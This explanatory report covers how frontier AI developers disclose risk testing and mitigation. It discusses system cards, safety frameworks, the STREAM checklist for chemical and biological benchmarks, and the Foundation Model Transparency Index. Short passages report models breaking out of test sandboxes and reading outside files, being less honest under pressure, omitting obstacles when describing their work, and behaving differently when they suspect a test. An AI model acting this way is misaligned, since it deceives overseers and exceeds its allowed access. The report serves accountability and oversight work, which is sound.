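# Transparency reporting by frontier AI developers: what to disclose about risk testing and mitigation, and whether reports can be compared across countries

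## What developers report about risk, to whom, and what makes reports comparable

Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, publish documents describing which severe risks they tested their models for, what they found and what they did about it. They also share some of this information with governments, along with some that they don't publish. Companies began reporting voluntarily, but since 2025 several laws have made some reporting compulsory.

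On 1 September 2026 the American developer Anthropic released one language model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has safeguards that block dangerous work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with the pair, contains more than 200 pages of test results on weapons, hacking, deception and other subjects, but its argument about risk relies on other documents. Anthropic measures the model against thresholds in two standing policies, the Responsible Scaling Policy and the Frontier Compliance Framework. It wrote the second to meet its obligations in California and the European Union. It then states the model's risk as a change from the assessment in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August.

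### Four kinds of document

A safety framework, such as the Responsible Scaling Policy, is a developer's standing policy on which risks it tests for, what results trigger action and what safeguards follow. It contains promises about what the developer will do, but few test results. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, frameworks usually include ways of identifying severe risks, thresholds of capability, methods for telling whether a model has crossed one, mitigations (measures that lower a risk, such as training a model to refuse or filtering its outputs) and rules on who inside the company makes decisions.

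The results are in the system card, which a developer publishes with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. Anthropic issues one with every release, and its releases are frequent. It published a card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, the September card less than three months later, and another in November, when *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version.

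An organisation-level report describes a company's general practices. Anthropic's August report covers all its models as of 15 July 2026 and includes notes on unreleased ones. Keeping this report separate from the card makes sense because much of the case that a model will do no serious harm inside the company rests on monitoring and security, which need not change with each release. The September card therefore only updates that case. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes this way of reporting changes but warns that a company can dismiss each change as minor and go on defending an argument that the changes together have undermined.

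Confidential filings to a regulator are the fourth kind. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, for instance, submit a Safety and Security Model Report to the European Commission's AI Office before a model goes on the market. A filing can include details that no company would publish, but outsiders cannot check whether it matches the public card.

### From model cards to law

The system card developed from the model card, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019. The newsletter post *The Claude 4 System Card is a Wild Read* (2025) compares the original idea to a nutrition label on food, with a standard summary of a model's architecture, training data and known limits. The post says competition then drove the leading companies to stop publishing technical details and fill their cards with safety testing. In 2023, the G7 governments began the Hiroshima process, which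 produced a voluntary code of conduct and later a questionnaire for developers.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, companies promised in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments to write and publish safety frameworks. The Frontier Model Forum counts 16 companies at the summit. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers developments to June 2026, counts 20 signatories because others joined later. Under the commitments, each company sets its own thresholds and may withhold from the public anything that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, though it should share more with trusted bodies such as its home government. The Forum later counted 12 developers that had published a framework. Nine are American companies or parts of one, and the others are Cohere of Canada, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and NAVER of South Korea.

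US states then began passing binding rules. California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December, and Illinois approved a similar bill in 2026. CSIS compared nine texts, including these three, the EU Code and the Seoul commitments, and found four duties in all of them: write a safety framework, publish it (with redactions if necessary), assess the model's risks and reduce them. The more demanding American proposals failed, and the ones that became law resemble what the companies were already doing. Legislators thus adopted practices that each developer had worked out for itself and that had never included a common format.

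### From a threat to a remaining risk

A report on a model's risk, whatever its format, describes a sequence that starts with a threat, followed by a test of the model's capability, the result, a mitigation, a test of that mitigation, and a judgment on the remaining risk. In the September card, the part on known biological and chemical weapons includes most of these steps.

The threat, which Anthropic labels CB-1, is a model that significantly helps people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Anthropic tested for this ability with dangerous capability evaluations, which check whether a model can do something that could contribute to severe harm. In two long exercises, the model had to plan the acquisition of a pathogen from start to finish. A third test consisted of virology questions with images. In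 a fourth, the model designed DNA fragments meant to get past the screening that gene-synthesis companies apply to orders.

For several of these scores, Anthropic tested an earlier version of the model that lacked the usual training to refuse, because a refusal could be mistaken for an inability. This choice is part of elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, fine-tuning and repeated attempts to draw out the most a model can do. Poor elicitation can make a dangerous model look harmless, so readers need to know how testers got a score in order to interpret it.

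The results were mixed. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on the planning exercises, above the 0.80 that Anthropic had set in advance as notable. It scored 0.58 on the virology questions, where human experts averaged 0.221. On the DNA task, it met all five criteria for one of ten pathogens, while Anthropic's mark for even "low concern" was all ten. Anthropic has doubts about the DNA task because the automatic grading may pass designs that would never yield a working virus and reject some that might. Anthropic concluded that the model may have crossed the CB-1 threshold and treats it as though it had.

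Because of that decision, Anthropic runs classifiers, separate programs that monitor conversations in real time and block dangerous ones, and it controls who can be exempted from them. It also pays people who report ways around the safeguards, prepares to respond quickly to new ones, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

Testing a mitigation is separate work from testing a capability, and a case from OpenAI shows why it matters. SecureBio, an outside group of biosecurity specialists, examined an OpenAI model before its release on 17 November 2026 and described the work in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI protects the model in two layers, by training it to refuse and by running classifiers around it. SecureBio received access on 26 October, including to a variant with the classifiers off. That variant rarely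 refused requests for help evading DNA screening, although earlier OpenAI models had refused them under the same condition. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full safeguards had refused all along, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness in the refusal training.

Developers take the last step by judgment, without a formula. Anthropic calls the remaining CB-1 risk low, "but still not negligible". Mowshowitz read the November card for Mythos 5.2 and agreed that the model fell short of CB-2, the next biological threshold, which concerns novel weapons. But he still wanted to know what higher number would have changed the conclusion.

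Mowshowitz disputes another conclusion in that card more sharply. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the pace of the company's own AI progress, and Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 had not reached it. Mowshowitz pointed to an estimate of 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.62 to 2.28, which does not rule out a doubling. By his account, one day after the release Anthropic announced in an update to its S-1, the filing an American company makes before selling shares to the public, that it had met the threshold. The threshold applies where the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" the acceleration, and Anthropic now expected it from future models. The card and the filing would therefore have given readers opposite impressions of whether the threshold had been met.

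### Who reads the reports, and what companies keep back

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of scholars in September 2024 how the state should approach frontier AI. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) responded in June 2025 with *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The report's motto is "trust but verify", and it considers what developers should disclose and to whom. They say outsiders know too little about how companies acquire data, their safety and security practices, their testing before release and the effects of their models afterwards. They want companies to publish more, and they also recommend protection for whistleblowers, legal safe harbours for independent testers and a system for reporting harmful events once a model is in use.

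It matters who receives a report because readers use the same facts differently. A regulator can hold a company to its own framework and, where the law allows, punish a breach. Outside researchers can repeat a test or find flaws in it. A business customer mostly needs to know how the safeguards will affect its work. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) explains that Fable 5.2 blocks penetration testing (trial attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) and most biology research, and that an older model answers instead. A security firm would want to know that before it signs a contract. Rival developers can copy a good safeguard, which the Frontier Model Forum encourages, but they can also learn how far ahead a competitor is. Members of the public seldom read a 200-page report, so they depend on journalists and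 bloggers who have read it.

Companies' strongest reason for withholding information is to prevent misuse. Anthropic published its experts' ratings of the catastrophic scenarios they had worked out with the model, along with the rating scale, but a full account of the scenarios would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Companies also withhold information to protect trade secrets. The September card gives little detail on training data beyond a "proprietary mix" of sources, and the laws that CSIS compared let companies redact for commercial reasons. Outsiders cannot easily tell which reason explains a given redaction.

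Limited time and expertise restrict how much testing there is to report. Expert panels and uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help, require both, and Anthropic may skip them for models that do not advance the frontier. Outside testers also work under time pressure; SecureBio, for example, delivered its preliminary findings four days after it got access.

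Developers also have an incentive to make their reports look good, because they choose the tests, run most of them, set the pass marks and sell the product. The recent cards are still franker than that incentive alone would predict. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5.1 had exploited a flaw to read files outside its test environment, and that it is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its new models more often omit known obstacles when they report on their work. However, readers of a card cannot see whether the company ran other tests and left them out.

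### Three kinds of comparison

Even a frank report is hard to judge on its own. Readers want to know whether one model is riskier than another, or one company more careful than another. Reports are comparable when readers can tell whether they differ because the models or practices differ, or only because the tests, definitions or write-ups do. The obstacles differ for comparisons between companies, over time and between countries.

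OpenAI's and Anthropic's cybersecurity ratings are hard to compare because each company wrote its own definitions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates the company's two new models "Critical" for cybersecurity, a step above "High". Eight days earlier, Anthropic had judged that Mythos 5.2 did not reach Anthropic's upper cyber threshold, Tier 2. These ratings therefore don't establish that OpenAI's models are more capable of hacking. Scores from a shared test are a more reliable basis for comparison, but only if the test was run in the same way on both models. Anthropic generally takes its figures for competitors' models from the competitors' published results or from public leaderboards. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that practice still varies considerably, and says one reason to harmonise it is to allow meaningful comparison between organisations.

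Comparing results over time is sometimes easier, because a single company controls the tests. Anthropic put several of its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed test environment, and most of the tasks could only be solved by breaking out. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. These figures are comparable, but Mythos 5.2 was also more likely than earlier Claude models to say it suspected a test, and some of the improvement may be due to that suspicion.

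In other cases, the tests or thresholds change between reports. Anthropic updated its virology question test before the September card. Claude Opus 5 had beaten Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version, but Mythos 5 led by 0.59 to 0.55 on the new one. Anthropic considers such differences too small to matter, which is plausible, but if a reader mixed scores from the two versions, the ranking could depend on which scores they used. Anthropic also plans to drop the DNA screening test from future cards, and its August report lists revised thresholds for automated AI research and for novel weapons.

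The layout of system cards also changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in early September, puts the assessment of severe risks in its tenth chapter, on page 71. The GPT-6.2 card, published less than eleven weeks later, puts that assessment near the front. Cards can also change after publication. Anthropic corrected the model's name on several charts in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 two days after issuing it.

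Legal differences also make reports harder to compare across countries. CSIS found that current American state bills define catastrophe by high thresholds, more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The EU also counts other harms, including rights violations and large-scale manipulation, and covers more models. In its September card, Anthropic reported testing whether Mythos 5.1 could run an online influence campaign by itself. The score fell in the range of the company's threshold for harmful manipulation, but Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become too easy and its targets were simulated people. Large-scale manipulation is on the EU's list of risks but not on the core list in the American bills, so a developer that answered only to American states could omit such a test, which would make its report look more favorable.

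## Three system cards checked against one standard for reporting biology tests

System cards often leave out what a dangerous capability evaluation contained and how the developer ran it, so even two results on the same test are hard to compare. In August 2025, eight researchers from organisations including the research institute GovAI and the evaluation groups METR and SecureBio proposed a checklist of what a card should contain. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) covers only benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. A benchmark is a test in which a model works through a fixed set of questions or tasks and receives a score. The researchers revised their drafts after comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. The checklist is similar to medicine's CONSORT guidelines, which list what researchers should report about a clinical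 trial.

STREAM grades how well a card reports a test, not the quality of the test or the safety of the model. A developer could run a bad test, draw the wrong conclusion and still get full marks, provided the card gave enough detail for an outsider to spot the mistakes. A card with a low grade might describe a harmless model. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using the grade to decide whether a model is safe.

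Each criterion earns one point, half a point or nothing. To earn half a point, a card must include everything on a short list of minimum details. Only information in the card itself counts. Even if human experts' scores on a benchmark appear in the paper that introduced it, a developer must repeat them in the card to get credit. This rule is strict, but it spares readers from assembling the evidence and makes omissions easy to see.

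### The six categories

Threat relevance is the link between a test and a way of causing harm. The card should describe who might misuse the model, what they would try to make and which ability they would need from it. It should also include a sample question and state which scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks that ability. Otherwise readers cannot tell whether a high score is alarming or irrelevant. In an invented example that McCaslin and colleagues offer as a template, a score below 60 per cent, the level of a science undergraduate, rules out expert skill in laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score only means that more testing is needed, because answering multiple-choice questions is easier than working in a laboratory.

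The category on test construction, grading and scoring covers how many questions a test has, what form the answers take, where the answer key came from and how answers are marked. If a card omits these, readers cannot tell how much of a score is due to the model and how much to the marking. Errors in the answer key can lower scores, as can a rubric that rejects correct answers in unexpected units, while multiple-choice options can raise scores by giving hints. Many developers now use another AI model to grade answers, and earlier research found that such graders favour models from their own family. A card should therefore name the grading model and report how well its marks agreed with those of human experts.

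For elicitation, developers should report which version of the model they tested, which safeguards were active, and what prompts, tools, computing budget and number of attempts they used. Without this information, readers cannot tell whether a low score reflects a lack of ability, a refusal or too little effort by the testers. Testing a version without safeguards only partly solves this problem, because the extra training that removes refusals can also damage performance. On two biology and chemistry tests in an earlier OpenAI card, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without. McCaslin and colleagues consider testing both versions ideal.

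For model performance, a card should give suitable summary figures, usually the average and the highest score, along with a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs and any results under different conditions. An average alone can hide that a model usually gives useless answers but occasionally gives a very dangerous one. Without a margin of error, readers can't tell whether a new model's higher score reflects improvement or chance.

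A baseline, preferably the performance of human experts on the same test, lets readers judge what level of skill a score of 60 per cent represents. The card should state how many experts took the test, what qualifications they had, how the developer recruited them, and how much time and help they got. Tired or poorly motivated experts can score low, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

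The last category, results interpretation, applies once to a whole set of tests. Developers should state their conclusion about risk, how much each piece of evidence contributed to it and what results would have changed it. They should also forecast how the model's performance might improve in the coming months, and disclose how long their staff had to consider the results before release and whether anyone disagreed. When a card omits these points, a reader may understand every score but not know whether different scores would have changed the developer's conclusion.

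### How three cards from 2025 compared

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the system cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. It came out two months after STREAM, which Reed, McCaslin and Righetti had co-written. The companies published their cards between April and June 2025, before the checklist existed, so they could not have written them to fit it.

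For most tests, two analysts separately compared the card with each criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three authors then met to resolve differences, by consensus if possible and otherwise by majority vote. Only one analyst initially assessed the Gemini card, for lack of time, but all three authors reviewed it together. They then sent the draft findings to each company's safety team and considered its objections before finalizing the grades.

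STREAM contains 28 criteria, but the study gives its totals out of 23 because no single test has to meet all 28. Three criteria apply only when people grade the answers and three only when a model does, and neither set applies to a multiple-choice test. Another three apply only when there is a human baseline, and two only when there is not. The most criteria a test can have is therefore 23, for a test with a human baseline and one kind of grader.

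Of the 23, at least one card fully met eight for at least one test, and at least one card partly met another eight. No card met the remaining seven even in part. These totals flatter the individual cards, because they take the best example of each item from anywhere in the three documents. Results for single tests were lower:

| System card | Test | Criteria at least partly met | Criteria that applied |
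|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols, open-ended answers) | 11 | 20 as printed, probably 23 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench subset (biology research, multiple choice) | 11 | 23 as printed, probably 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology questions; a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge | 5 on each | 19 |

The paper appears to have swapped the two uncertain totals, since an open-ended test needs grading criteria and a multiple-choice test does not. The Opus 4 and Gemini rows show the best result of any test in those cards, so even the best-documented tests met only about half of the criteria that applied to them, and some of those only in part.

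The three cards omitted different details. All three included a version of the same virology test, but only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for it, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave the scores of human experts. Each company could have improved its card by including details that its competitors reported. Reed and colleagues point out that some of the missing details, such as the number of questions, were available in the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so adding them would have taken little work.

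Google's chart compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models, which showed progress but not what level the model had reached. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini outscored the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. However, Reed and colleagues acknowledge that the experts took a harder version of the virology test than the model did, so that comparison may overstate Gemini's ability.

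The seven criteria that no card met include some of the most useful. None of the cards included a sample question. The Opus 4 card, for example, described a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but did not show whether they required planning or just the recall of facts. None gave full details of elicitation. None specified concretely what combination of results would have changed the company's conclusion, although Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may prefer to weigh the evidence as a whole rather than bind themselves to a formula. They suggest that companies publish an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk, which they could revise later.

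The study is small, and its three graders had helped write the standard. They concede that others could reasonably grade some items differently. They also chose comparatively detailed cards. Some other companies had published no card for their leading model or had said too little about biology to be worth comparing, so the industry average was probably worse.

### One virology test in two formats

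OpenAI's results on the Virology Capabilities Test show how a single choice of method can change what a reader concludes. In the test, which SecureBio developed, a model has to work out what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI used a multiple-choice format with one correct answer per question. Its new model, o3, and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent. A reader would naturally conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at solving problems in a virology laboratory.

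SecureBio recommends a harder format, in which the model must identify every correct answer on the list. When it tested the two models this way, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent. Both scores fell, but a nine-point gap appeared between the models.

Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may be saturated, meaning that scores no longer rise even when models improve. This is plausible because a model can choose a single answer by recognising one correct statement or ruling out the others, whereas the harder version also tests it on the rest of the list. Some biology benchmarks have levelled off well below 100 per cent, probably because of errors in their questions or answers, so saturation at 59 per cent is possible.

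OpenAI did disclose the single-answer format. It could not have explained how this differed from SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio published its recommendation after the o3 card. The early version of the test that OpenAI used also had a slightly different set of questions, so the format is the most likely reason for the different result, but not the only possible one.

Another possibility is chance, and to assess it a reader needs to know how many questions there were. Suppose that each model's score comes from an independent sample of n questions. The standard error of the difference between 44 and 35 per cent is then

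√(0.44 × 0.56 / n + 0.35 × 0.65 / n),

and a 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the nine-point gap. With 100 questions, the margin is about 13.5 points. The true difference could lie anywhere from 4.5 points in o1's favour to 22.5 points in o3's, so the test would not show which model was better. With 300 questions, the margin shrinks to about 7.8 points and the whole interval favours o3. The gap becomes larger than the margin at about 225 questions.

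The published test has 322 questions, according to the 2025 paper by Jasper Götting and colleagues that introduced it. With that many questions, the margin is about 7.5 points, and the interval runs from 1.5 to 16.5. The improvement is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The tie at 59 per cent was weak evidence that o3 had not improved, because equal scores on a test of this length are compatible with a true difference of more than seven points in either direction.

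This calculation is approximate because the two models answered the same questions. If they tended to fail on the same ones, the real margin would be smaller, but an outsider would need the results for each question to calculate it. Running the test more times is no substitute for adding questions, because repeated runs average out the variation in a model's answers but can't show how it would have done on questions outside the test. STREAM therefore requires both the number of questions and the number of runs.

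Anthropic still used the virology test in its June 2026 system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and updated the test before the September card. If the new version is about as long as the published test, two models scoring between 50 and 60 per cent would have to differ by nearly eight percentage points for a reader to rule out chance by the method above.

### Details too dangerous to publish

Some of the information covered by STREAM could help an attacker. A sample question might name a pathogen and a way to make it more harmful, and a full account of elicitation might explain how to get around a model's safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers black out the dangerous words in a sample question and leave enough text to show how difficult the task is. For other details, they recommend attestation, in which the developer shows the withheld material to an independent party,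 such as a government AI safety institute, and the card includes that party's statement of what it saw and concluded.

A developer that withholds details but has someone attest to them loses no points for the omission. Reed and colleagues applied the same rule when they graded the three cards, and they recommend attestation for commercially valuable elicitation methods too. Companies therefore lose their best excuse for not reporting, since they can protect a secret and still let someone check the work.

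However, an attestation gives the public a conclusion without the evidence behind it. Two cards could get the same grade for elicitation, one by describing its methods and the other by citing an outsider who found the methods adequate, but only the first would let readers compare its methods with another company's. An attestation's value also depends on its scope. An institute may confirm that a developer followed good practice in prompting a model without agreeing that the model is safe.

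Much also depends on who the outside evaluator is and what access it gets. SecureBio's published rules for its own assessments build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators. SecureBio asks for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, discloses which versions it received, and says publicly if its access was too limited. Developers can read a report before publication and ask for confidential business information to be removed, but they cannot remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

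SecureBio accepts money from some companies to cover testing costs, though never on terms that depend on the results, and it discloses the funding. It also built the virology test, and two of STREAM's eight authors work there. None of this suggests that its findings are biased. But few organisations have the expertise to assess these risks, and those that do often have several roles, so readers need such disclosures to decide how much weight to give an attestation.

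### System cards in late 2026

More recent cards contain some of what the three 2025 cards lacked. In its September 2026 card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave some thresholds it had set in advance, a human baseline for the virology test, and information about the model version it tested, all of which developers should report under STREAM.

Anthropic also disclosed the resources allowed in a test of analysing and designing RNA sequences. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the task. The model could use tools for up to two hours and had access to a graphics processor and up to one million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. An outside review posted on the forum LessWrong, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, used these figures to question the result. It priced the tokens at $50 and a specialist's time at $150 to $250 an hour, and estimated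 that the humans had received two to ten times as many resources as the model.

That estimate is rough, since a dollar of tokens and a dollar of wages don't buy the same thing. But the reviewers reasonably ask Anthropic to give the model a larger budget, show how its score changes as the budget grows, or explain why the current limit is enough. STREAM has a criterion for results under varied conditions for much the same reason. The reviewers could raise this point only because Anthropic had published the budget.

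The reviewers were also concerned that the conclusion rested on the judgment of so few people. Anthropic had decided that Mythos 5.1 did not reach CB-2, its threshold for help with novel weapons, largely because experts found the model's strategic judgment and technical guidance lacking. By the reviewers' reading, fewer than ten experts may have taken part in these exercises, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. The reviewers still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

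The first version of STREAM covers benchmarks but not evidence of this kind, which comes from exercises in which people work with a model. In November, Anthropic again used such an exercise in its card for Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz quotes at length. Teams worked on two scenarios, one of them about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the teams' reports without the model, up from 8.4 days for Claude Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. But no report has ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

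The estimates of time saved depend on what graders and participants believed would have happened without the model. A study with a control group would measure that directly. McCaslin and colleagues include preliminary advice on reporting studies with human participants. They want developers to explain how they chose the task, why they measured success as they did and whether they consulted specialists, and to state the study's limits. For instance, participants may have to work with a harmless substitute for a dangerous pathogen, and a study that lasts a few days may not show what a novice could learn in months.

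Mowshowitz complained that he could not tell what higher number would have triggered CB-2, and Reed and colleagues found the same omission in all three cards from 2025. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, the version of the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on thresholds that rule a capability in or out and more on an overall assessment of risk. This may well be a better way to make decisions when individual tests are unreliable. But readers can no longer infer from a pass mark what evidence would change the assessment, so describing that evidence in advance becomes more important.

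Human baselines are becoming less informative too. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* states that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks. Once a model is well ahead of the experts, their score no longer helps readers judge how dangerous a further improvement would be. STREAM lets developers omit a human baseline in that case if they explain why and offer another point of comparison. The previous model is an obvious choice, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that if each model only has to resemble the last one, a dangerous level of ability can come to seem normal.

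The rule that everything must be in one document fits current practice less well than it did in 2025. Anthropic now divides its case between system cards and a separate risk report. Cards also change after release. On 22 September, OpenAI (2026) added a note to its GPT-6 Astra card saying it had updated some alignment evaluations, and put the model's results on the new versions in an appendix. A week later it added an appendix on a new product, a set of agents that run continuously on the same model. Dated entries let readers see what has changed, but anyone who grades or compares cards now has to record which edition they used.

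The two companies also differ in their outside testing of biology risks. SecureBio tested several OpenAI models before release, including GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic gave outside testers access to a near-final version of Mythos 5.1 to examine other risks, such as the model's ability to act autonomously, but *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the company disclosed no outside assessment for chemical and biological weapons. SecureBio publishes its own reports when disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. This protects its independence, but under STREAM a developer would get credit for the findings only if it repeated them in its system card.

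McCaslin and colleagues expected that others could extend the checklist fairly easily to cybersecurity and to AI systems that improve themselves. GovAI has published a related proposal on safeguards, *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, which is separate from STREAM. It recommends that developers test their safeguards on shared benchmarks, report how often the safeguards block harmless requests, and disclose how easily people can get around them. It also recommends a separate assessment for each major way of offering a model. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model with different biology safeguards, so a single result for both would leave readers unsure which product it described.

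## An index that scores companies in several countries on what they disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they disclose about their main AI model, from its training data to how people use it, so it covers far more than STREAM's biology and chemistry tests. "Foundation models" are large models that can do many tasks, and they include frontier developers' models. Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have published three editions of the index since October 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest, which came out in December 2025 and was the first to include Chinese companies.

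### How a company gets its score

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its capabilities, risks and release, and 36 concern its use and effects. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and a sample answer. A company earns one point for each indicator it satisfies, so naming a cloud provider counts as much as publishing the results of risk tests.

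The team contacted 23 companies in 2025, and seven agreed to write a report addressing every indicator. A company that writes its own report can include information it has never published. The team wrote reports for six other important companies from public documents, using an AI agent to help search these kinds of sources. The agent found relevant material that the researchers had missed but also returned irrelevant material, so people had to check its work. The remaining ten companies declined or did not reply, and received no score.

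Two researchers scored each indicator separately, agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Companies then saw their initial scores and could object or supply more information. On average, a company clarified or corrected about 19 indicators and gained nearly ten points, so its score partly reflects how much effort it put into the exercise. The Stanford institute that houses the index has partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say it did not affect the scoring.

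The 13 companies averaged 41 points, or 40.69 before rounding:

| Company | Headquarters | Total out of 100 | Risks and mitigations, out of 10 | Author of the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | US | 95 | 9 | Company |
| Writer | US | 72 | 4 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | 66 | 6 | Company |
| Anthropic | US | 46 | 7 | Index team |
| Google | US | 41 | 3 | Company |
| Amazon | US | 39 | 5 | Company |
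| OpenAI | US | 35 | 7 | Company |
| DeepSeek | China | 32 | 2 | Index team |
| Meta | US | 31 | 1 | Company |
| Alibaba | China | 26 | 0 | Index team |
| Mistral | France | 18 | 1 | Index team |
| Midjourney | US | 14 | 0 | Index team |
| xAI | US | 14 | 0 | Index team |

### Risks and mitigations

The fourth column adds up the five indicators on risks and the five on mitigations, the ones closest to what a system card covers. The companies rank differently on these ten indicators than on the total. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, came second overall but earned only four of the ten points. OpenAI came seventh overall but earned seven, as many as Anthropic. Its total is low largely because it disclosed almost nothing about its data and computing power.

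Nine companies listed the risks they had considered, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for risks before release and published the results at release. 12 of the 13 companies published tests of their models' capabilities. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability results more often because good ones help to sell a model, while risk results can expose a company to lawsuits.

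Only five companies named the outside parties they had hired to evaluate risks. The published totals imply that just two companies earned the separate point for identifying outsiders who had evaluated the model before release. IBM was the only company to release the code and prompts that others would need to repeat its risk tests.

More companies described their mitigations than published evidence that the mitigations worked. Eight listed the mitigations they had added in training, and five of those matched them to particular risks. Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well theirs worked, but no company gave outsiders enough to repeat such tests.

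A company earns a point in the index for publishing something on a subject, and the requirement can be easy to meet. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for risk evaluation with o3 and Claude 4, although the cards for o3 and Claude Opus 4 met only about half of STREAM's criteria on their best-documented tests. The index also defines risk broadly. IBM earned all five risk points, but the results that Wan and colleagues quote from its report cover subjects such as explicit content, discrimination and substance abuse, with no separate score for weapons or hacking. A company could therefore score very well here without reporting any dangerous capability evaluations.

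### How much of the fall is due to conduct

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Meta dropped from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article by members of the index team, mentions that the criteria had changed but still presents the fall as a decline in transparency. Wan and colleagues list several possible causes, including changes in the indicators, companies and reporting methods, but do not estimate how much of the fall is due to companies disclosing less.

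Their figures do allow an estimate of how much of the fall came from the change in companies. Nine companies appear in both editions. They averaged about 55 in 2024, three points below that year's overall average, because the companies that later left the index had scored higher. In 2025 the nine averaged 49, and the four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, which brought the overall average down to 41. Roughly two-thirds of the 17-point fall therefore comes from scoring different companies, and the average for the nine fell by only five or six points.

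Some of that smaller fall may come from a change in how the team gathered evidence. All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024, but the team wrote Anthropic's and Mistral's in 2025. The other seven companies' scores fell by less than two points on average, because gains of 31 points at IBM and 16 at Writer almost cancelled out the losses at Meta, OpenAI, Google, Amazon and AI21 Labs.

The indicators changed more than the companies did. Nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made the other 36 by revising, splitting or merging older ones. The team also made several indicators stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point by saying that its model was capable of "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. A company could therefore lose points even if it disclosed the same information as the year before.

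Even so, some companies clearly did disclose less. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped giving the size of its training data. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a system card, although, as Fortune (2025) reported, it had pledged at the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major new models. Google released the card later, but it did not get the index's point for risk evaluation, which requires companies to publish the results at release.

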